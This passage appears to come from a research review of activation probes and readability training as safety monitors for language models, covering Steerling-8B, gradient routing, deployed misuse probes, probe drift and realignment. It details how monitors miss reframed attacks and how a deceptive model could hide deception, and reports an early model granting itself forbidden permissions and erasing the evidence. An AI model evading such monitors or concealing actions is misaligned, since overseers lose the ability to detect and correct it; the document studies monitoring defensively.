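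A head that ignores the text could achieve a concept loss about as low as Steerling-8B's. In a held-out test, the labelling classifier assigned about 8 of the 33,732 labels to each chunk. If the text used to evaluate Steerling-8B has a similar number of labels per chunk, a head that gives every concept the same small probability would have a loss of about 0.0023. Dingeto had the same problem with rare words.

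A better sign is an AUC of 96.2% for detecting known concepts in held-out text, which Guide Labs reported when it released the model. How much this means depends on whether Guide Labs pooled the scores for all concepts before computing the AUC, which it doesn't say. For example, if one concept is present in half of all chunks and another in 1%, a head that always outputs these two frequencies has an AUC of 0.5 for each concept alone. Its AUC on the pooled scores is 0.82, because the common concept always scores higher. In the earlier experiments of Ismail and colleagues, the detection AUC stayed flat as models grew, so the claim that concepts become clearer with scale doesn't hold for every measure.

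Concept contribution is also flawed, because it can be high even when the concepts' effects cancel out. If the known concepts add 10 to a token's score, the unknown ones subtract 10 and the residual adds 1, concept contribution is 95%, although the net score comes entirely from the residual. It also doesn't measure the labelled concepts separately, so a module whose unknown part reproduced all of $h$ would get 100% with no labelled concepts active.

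The independence loss was hard to forecast. Extrapolating from the small models by compute alone gave 2.16 for Steerling-8B, and the measured loss was better, at 1.55. A fit that used model size and training tokens separately explained the small models' results better, but it predicted 0.62. The loss also depends on the length of $\hat u$, and quadruples when that length doubles. The rise to 2.863 after instruction tuning may therefore reflect more overlap between the two parts, longer vectors, or both.

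### Harmfulness and deception in Steerling-8B

Madsen and colleagues don't name the eight alignment-relevant labels or report how well the model detects any of them. The AUC of 96.2% is an overall figure, and eight labels among 33,732 would hardly affect it. The larger list of content labels may include dangerous subjects, but these too have no published detection scores.

A "deception" label from this system would also mean something different from what a safety team needs. The labelling model receives a passage and a list of categories, and picks the categories relevant to the text. It could apply the label to an honest newspaper report about a fraud trial and miss a false claim that an AI agent's code passed its tests, since that claim may contain nothing that looks deceptive. Such labels could teach the model being trained to recognise deception as a topic, but they contain no information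 about whether that model believes what it writes.

The existing safety test concerns control of the model's responses. In *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026), Guide Labs gave Steerling-8B prompts about weapons, chemical agents, self-harm and manipulation. It then suppressed the concepts behind harmful answers, or replaced the concept strengths with those of the reply "I cannot help with that". Harmful responses fell from 80% to 29%. Guide Labs reports that this was better than fine-tuning a LLaMA-8B model on 10,000 corrective examples.

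Every prompt in this test came from a harmful category, so the model never had to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Copying the pattern of a refusal into every answer would lower the rate just as well, but it would make the model useless. The team reports no refusal rate for harmless prompts. In practice, an operator would need a reliable signal for when to intervene, which is the same problem as in monitoring.

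Nobody has published a test of whether a fresh probe reads harmfulness better in Steerling-8B than in an ordinary model. Madsen and colleagues' small models could be used for such a test, because they include versions with and without the concept module that have the same data and architecture. The test should probe middle layers as well as the last, because the module acts on the last layer and its labels may have affected earlier layers much less.

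### Confining what the model learns

Gradient routing uses labels to control where a network learns, without asking it to predict them. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced the method. When a chosen example passes through a layer with output $a$, they replace the output with

$$m\odot a+(1-m)\odot\text{stop}(a),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, $m$ is a mask and "stop" keeps a value but blocks its gradient. The output itself doesn't change. If $a = (3, 5)$, the mask is $(1, 0)$ and the gradient would have been $(0.2, -0.4)$, the next layer still receives $(3, 5)$, but the gradient that flows back is $(0.2, 0)$. The example can therefore teach the network only through the first entry.

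In the simplest experiment, a network compressed pictures of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and rebuilt the pictures from them. Cloud and colleagues routed the digits 0–4 to the first half of these numbers and 5–9 to the second half, and added a penalty on the size of the numbers. They then trained a separate decoder on the second half alone. It could rebuild 5–9, but for 0–4 it produced nearly the same blurred picture every time, so the second half had lost most of the information about which of those digits was in the picture. The decoder was a nonlinear network, which makes this a demanding test.

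The team also pretrained a 303-million-parameter language model while routing gradients for a single word. When the next token was "California", only the first entry of the activation could receive gradients in layers 6 to 18. After training, the tokens whose output weights pointed most strongly along that entry included "Oregon", "Texas", "Sacramento" and "Los", none of which the team had routed. They call this effect absorption. Adding a number to that entry made the model write about California.

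Absorption is attractive for safety because labels are always incomplete. If a developer routed a few thousand obviously harmful texts to one region of the model, what the model learned from related, unlabelled texts might also end up there. The developer could then delete the region. Cloud and colleagues tested this on a small model trained on children's stories, trying to make it forget stories about forests and trees. When only some of these stories were labelled, deleting the region worked better than removing the labelled stories from the training data.

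Confining a capability to part of a network is a different goal from making a concept readable to a monitor. Routing determines which parts of the network learn from certain examples. The other parts still process those examples, and may represent their subject because of what they learned from other examples. For instance, a model could lose the ability to write about forests but still represent that a text mentions one.

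Confining a concept to one region also doesn't guarantee that a linear probe can read it. Suppose a region's two entries are $(0, 0)$ for harmless texts, and for harmful texts are $(2, -1)$ half the time and $(-2, 1)$ the other half. The region contains all the information, but both classes average $(0, 0)$, so logistic regression would miss it. The California experiment avoided this problem by leaving only one entry to learn from, and a threshold on that entry might make a good detector. Cloud and colleagues tested whether the entry could steer the model's writing, but didn't measure how well it detects texts about California.

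## Whether trained readability makes monitoring easier

A good score from a newly trained probe shows that a concept is readable, but a useful monitor must also catch rare events without too many false alarms and keep working on new kinds of input and after the model is updated. Ideally, it would also read something that drives the model's behaviour. Experiments on trained readability have hardly tested any of this, so most of the evidence comes from probes on models that weren't trained for readability.

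### Catching rare events

Suppose one request in 10,000 is an attempt at serious misuse, and a monitor catches 95% of these attempts but also flags 1% of harmless requests. Out of a million requests, the monitor would catch 95 of the 100 attempts and flag 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless requests, so only about 1 alert in 106 would be correct. Catching all 100 attempts would barely change this fraction, but cutting the false-positive rate to 0.01% would make about half of the alerts correct.

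If the scores for harmful and harmless requests follow normal distributions with the same spread, the two averages for the monitor in the example are 3.97 standard deviations apart. Raising the monitor's threshold until half of the alerts are correct would cut detection from 95% to about 54%. To keep detection at 95% with half of the alerts correct, training would have to make the concept readable enough to widen the gap to about 5.4 standard deviations, or 35% more. Real scores often have longer tails, so the gap might have to be wider still.

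This improvement would raise the AUC only from 0.9975 to 0.9999. The experiments with auxiliary heads and toxicity probes mostly reported AUC or accuracy, usually on test sets far too small to reveal such a difference. Even if a probe raises no false alarms, a developer must test it on about 30,000 harmless requests to be 95% confident that its false-positive rate is below 0.01%.

An operator can also send the alerts to a second monitor. If the second monitor keeps 95% of the correct alerts and 1% of the false ones, about 90 correct and 100 false alerts remain. But this works only if the two monitors make different mistakes. If both flag chemistry homework as weapons research, the second will keep many of the first one's false alerts.

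### Reading activations or reading text

*Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) compared several monitors built on a version of GPT-4o at OpenAI. The tasks were to detect harassment, violence, wrong answers to factual questions, and the sentiment of film reviews. The simplest monitor asked the model whether a passage contained, for example, violence, and compared the model's scores for "Yes" and "No". This needs no labelled examples, but the model has to process the passage again.

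They also tested three kinds of linear probe. The first read the activation at the last token of the passage. The second, called a prompted probe, added the question to the passage and read the activation just before the model's answer. The third used features from a sparse autoencoder and took each feature's highest value in the passage.

Asking the model was a strong baseline when labels were scarce. With enough labels, all three kinds of probe could beat it, and they were much better than it at detecting wrong answers. Prompted probes needed the fewest labels. They also generalized well from English to other languages and from one text format to another, doing at least as well as ordinary last-token probes. The autoencoder probes did worse than the ordinary ones in two of the four comparisons.

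Adding a question to the prompt can therefore get the model to gather the relevant information at one position, which is part of what training for readability is meant to do. This requires extra computation for every passage but no change to the model. If the model is judging its own output, however, the question could prompt a deceptive model to hide its deception. Tillman and Mossing note that a probe that adds no text avoids this risk.

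The comparison was somewhat unfair to text monitors because the team put little effort into the prompts and didn't let the model reason before answering. They also report anecdotally that a much smaller model fine-tuned for moderation matched or slightly beat their best methods on harassment and violence. Their results show that probes can beat asking the same model a simple question, but not that activations reveal more than a good text monitor can find.

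### Probes in deployed systems

Kramár and colleagues compared probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash with Gemini models prompted to detect cyberattack requests. The table shows an averaging linear probe, the probe the team selected for further tests, and two prompted models. The weighted error covers these and other test sets and counts false alarms on ordinary requests ten times as heavily as missed attacks.

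| Monitor | False alarms, ordinary requests | Missed short attacks | Missed long attacks | Missed known jailbreaks | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 1.1% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 70.5% | 6.2% |
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 2.4% | 2.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 16.0% | 13.4% | 10.6% | 2.2% |

The selected probe passes each activation through a small neural network, computes a weighted average over every window of ten tokens, and takes the highest result. The team trained both probes only on short prompts and applied them to the same model, so the improvement comes entirely from the probe's design. Training a probe on long prompts also worked, but cost 22 times as much.

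The paper's results table gives a variant of the selected probe a weighted error of 2.5%, worse than both Flash and Pro, although the text describes that variant as outperforming all the language models. The probes are still very good for their cost. When the team used a probe for the clear cases and sent the uncertain ones to Flash, the measured error was lower than for Flash alone, though the error bars are wide, and the cost was about a fiftieth of Flash's.

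Used alone, any of these monitors would produce mostly false alerts. If one request in 10,000 were an attack, the rates for short prompts imply that about 1 in 78 alerts from the selected probe would be correct, and about 1 in 34 from Flash. The monitors also miss some new attacks. When Gemini rewrote attack requests as parts of a story, the selected probe missed 42% of them and Flash missed 21%.

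Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic kept their probe linear but changed how they trained it. A label such as "harmful" covers a whole exchange, which may begin harmlessly, so they averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens at a time and weighted the loss towards positions where its harm scores were highest. The probe also used activations from every layer of the model. They tested it on about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to extract information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. With thresholds set to flag 0.1% of ordinary chats, the probe outperformed a small text classifier and almost matched one fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, but it flagged more of the harmless scientific requests.

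The probe's scores correlated less with the Haiku classifier's than the two text classifiers' scores did with each other, and combining the probe with the Haiku classifier worked better than using either alone. Tillman and Mossing gained almost nothing from combining a probe with the model's own answer. The results may differ because their probe and answer came from the same model, whereas Anthropic's text classifier was a separate model trained for the task.

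The probe escalated about 5.5% of real traffic, and the final system averages the two scores for each escalated exchange. If one exchange in 10,000 were dangerous, at most 1 in 550 escalated exchanges would be dangerous. A first stage that takes little compute can work with such poor precision because the second stage removes most of the false alarms.

The final system used about an eighth of the computation of an earlier two-stage system without probes. The evidence that it is also more robust is weak. Testers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts, compared with five in 569,000 for the earlier system. At the earlier system's rate, we would expect about 1.7 in 198,000 attempts, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

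Both teams fitted probes to existing models, and neither paper describes training Gemini or Claude to make harmfulness easier for a probe to read. Companies don't publish everything about their training, so some deployed models may have been trained for readability. Guide Labs has released Steerling-8B, a model trained with labelled concepts, but no one has published a test of it as a monitor for misuse.

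### When the model changes and the probe doesn't

A probe fitted on one version of a model may fail on the next. In Dingeto's experiments with small models, the performance of fixed probes fell to near chance within 1,500 steps of further training. Duan studied milder updates on two larger models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. Duan fitted linear probes at six layers for four safety-related tasks, then tested the unchanged probes after 12 kinds of update.

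Quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits, did little harm to the probes. Only 1.9% of them lost 0.05 or more in AUC, and none fell below 0.70. LoRA fine-tuning, which trains small added matrices instead of all the weights, did much more harm. About 43% of probes lost at least 0.05, and one in seven fell below 0.70. When LoRA fine-tuning was applied to a quantized model, 54% of probes lost at least 0.05.

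The next table shows results for each task over all updates. Detection is measured at a 1% false-positive rate, and the changes are medians.

| What the probe detects | AUC before update | Change in AUC | Change in detection | Probes losing 0.05 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 0.946 | −0.024 | −10.0 points | 36% |
| High-stakes requests | 0.983 | −0.014 | −11.7 points | 21% |
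| Personal information | 0.848 | −0.089 | −6.7 points | 57% |
| Unsafe requests among safe lookalikes | 0.993 | −0.005 | −3.3 points | 8% |

The typical harmfulness probe's AUC fell by only 0.024, but its detection rate fell by 10 percentage points. A third of the cases are quantized models, which hardly changed, so the typical loss after fine-tuning is probably larger.

In most cases the concept was still readable, but its direction had moved, so the old probes failed. When Duan fitted new probes on the updated models in 42 cases, the new probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance.

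### Realigning an old probe

A developer can correct for this movement without new labels. The method is to run the same texts through both versions of the model and find an affine map, meaning a matrix $A$ and an offset $c$, that turns each new activation $h'$ into an approximation of the old one $h$:

$$h \approx Ah' + c.$$

The old probe then reads the mapped activation. Its score is

$$w\cdot(Ah'+c)+b = (A^\top w)\cdot h' + (w\cdot c+b),$$

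so the repaired probe is simply another linear probe, with weights $A^\top w$ and a new offset.

Suppose the old model's activation is $(1, 1)$ for harmful English requests, with harmfulness in the first entry and language in the second. After an update, the model stores language in the first entry and harmfulness in the second at half strength, so the same requests give $(1, 0.5)$. The old probe, with weights $(1, 0)$, now detects English. Swapping the entries back gives $(0.5, 1)$, but the old probe would still miss these requests if its threshold were 0.7. The correct map also doubles the harmfulness entry, which is equivalent to applying a probe with weights $(0, 2)$ to the new activations.

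Dingeto found that real drift involves both kinds of change. Rotating the activations recovered about half the lost performance. Nearly full recovery also required stretching or otherwise distorting them along 16 to 64 dimensions. An affine map fitted on about 7,000 pairs of activations restored the probes in all nine cases, including those where the two models came from separate training runs.

Duan tested the repair on 216 combinations of model, update, task and layer, of which 111 needed it. Realignment was enough for all 111 by a lenient standard, which counted a repair if it recovered half of the lost AUC or brought the AUC above 0.70. Typical results were much better than the standard required. Stale harmfulness probes returned to an AUC of about 0.955, compared with 0.951 before the update. But Duan reports the repairs only in AUC, so it isn't clear how much of the lost detection at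 1% false positives the repairs restored.

Realignment needs no new labels because it uses the old probe's scores instead. If the developer uses ordinary least squares to fit the map from the new model's activations to the old model's, the result is the same as fitting a new linear probe to those scores, so it copies the old probe's mistakes. Realignment could also fail if fine-tuning teaches a model to lie about a secret. The old model has no such secret, so the map would match the new model's activations when it lies to the old model's activations when it answered honestly. None of Duan's four tasks involved deception.

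A developer would have to keep the old model or its stored activations, along with several thousand varied texts. After each change to the weights, the developer would fit a map for every layer that a probe reads, then test the repaired probes on labelled examples at the thresholds used in deployment. Duan also trained a predictor that helped identify which probes were most likely to fail, so a team with little time could test those first.

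A model trained with auxiliary heads needs further upkeep, because readability can fade once the heads are removed, as it did in Dingeto's 64-word experiment. Realigning a probe can't reverse this, because the realigned probe is still linear and can't outperform the best linear probe fitted directly on the new activations. Keeping the heads in training would keep the concepts readable, but the heads change along with the model, so a separate probe could still become outdated and need realignment.

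### Which parts of a probe's signal affect behaviour

A probe may also read a signal that the model hardly uses. Tiwari and colleagues tested this with the truth probe described earlier, which read layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They had the model give wrong "True" or "False" answers to statements about topics such as cities, inventors and chemical elements. The probe separated true from false statements with an AUC of 0.98, so it detected whether the statement was true rather than whether the model's answer was a lie.

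The team used a sparse autoencoder to write each activation as a sum of feature directions $d_i$ with strengths $f_i$. The probe's score then splits in the same way:

$$w\cdot h \approx \sum_i f_i\,(w\cdot d_i).$$

The researchers ranked the 16,384 features by the size of $w\cdot d_i$, which measures how closely a feature's direction matches the probe's weights. A second ranking used how sensitive the model's preference for "True" over "False" was to small changes in each feature. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both lists, though fewer than one would be expected by chance.

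The first ranking does not account for how strongly a feature is active. A feature with $w\cdot d_i = 5$ and a strength of 0.1 adds 0.5 to the score, while one with $w\cdot d_i = 0.3$ and a strength of 10 adds 3. The team therefore also trained a method to select the features that contributed most to the score. They then deleted 16 features chosen by each approach and measured how many answers flipped and how much the probe's score changed.

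| Deleted features | Answers flipped | Relative change in probe score |
|---|---|---|
| Largest contribution to the probe's score | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Closest match to the probe's weights | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Largest effect on the answer by gradient | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

Deleting the probe's whole direction flipped 18.1% of answers. Deleting only the features that contributed most to its score had almost the same effect, so the probe did read something that the model used. The probe's weights alone don't show which features matter, but this is less damaging to probes than the paper's title, *Decodability is Not Causality*, might suggest.

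Still, about 82% of answers stayed the same when the whole direction was removed. Later layers may have rebuilt some of the signal, but the result suggests that further training could weaken what this probe reads without changing most of the model's answers.

The experiment also provides little evidence about deception. In a test with 800 statements, the model answered "True" to 710. Deleting the features that were high in both rankings changed 86 of these answers to "False" and only 4 of the other 90 to "True". Accuracy fell from 40% to 33%, so the model did not become more honest. The features may have affected its general tendency to answer "True" as much as anything related to deceiving the user.

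A feature's effect on behaviour can also change as training continues. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) compares the model before and after post-training, and reports that the causal effects of individual features often changed. This made it hard to explain changes in the model's behaviour by how active the features were. A realigned probe might therefore detect the same concept as before, even though that concept now affects the model's behaviour differently.

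Even within one version, the same feature can have opposite effects. In one episode, the model searched a computer's memory for credentials it had not been given. Strongly amplifying a feature for unsafe and risky code made the model refuse to continue, while suppressing it made the model pursue the task by ordinary means. In some other cases, moderate amplification made the bad action more likely. A monitor that reads such a feature can detect that the model is representing something dangerous, but the model may be about to do it or to refuse.

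The system card also contains some of the few examples of concealment by an AI agent in real use. Features related to concealment and strategic manipulation became active while an early version of the model wrote code that gave it forbidden permissions and then erased the evidence. This is encouraging, but the researchers selected the transcripts and did not report how often the same features are active during harmless work. Without a false-alarm rate, we cannot tell whether the features would make a useful monitor.

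### Changing the model or improving the reader

Training for readability makes a chosen list of concepts easier to check. Concepts outside the list gain little or nothing, and if the labels are poor, the model learns the wrong distinction. The developer must also maintain both the readability and the probes.

The best argument for changing the model is that no probe can recover information that the activation lacks, and a linear probe can't use information that isn't encoded linearly. Better training data for the probe won't always solve this, because operators can't collect examples of attacks that nobody has invented yet. A consistent concept direction could help a probe detect such attacks. Dingeto's experiments also suggest that strong readability helps against an adversary. In one test, an attacker inserted false words into a description of an activation, choosing the words that would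 best fool an automatic score. A probe on the RECAP model still detected the lies with an AUC of 0.95, while a probe on the ordinary model did no better than chance. The lies were about which words a text contained, so this doesn't show that the same would hold for harmfulness.

The evidence is stronger for improving the probe than for training the model to be readable. Kramár and colleagues cut the share of long attacks missed from 99% to 3% without changing the model, a larger gain than any training experiment has convincingly shown for a safety concept. A team can fit a new probe when a new threat appears, whereas a model with auxiliary heads would need more training. A new probe also doesn't affect the quality of the model's answers, and keeping probes out of training preserves an independent check on the result. For harmful requests, I therefore expect most developers to gain more from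 better probes and a second-stage classifier than from retraining the model.

Changing the model may help more with deception, because existing probes are poor at detecting lies learned in training. The main obstacle is labeling deception, but a developer could instead train heads on facts that a program can check. Suppose an AI agent runs a test that fails. Training with a head could keep that failure readable while the agent writes its report, and a monitor could flag the report if the agent claims that every test passed. This would detect a false report but wouldn't show that the agent meant to mislead anyone. Dingeto's monitor similarly compared statements with activations, but only for words and story details.
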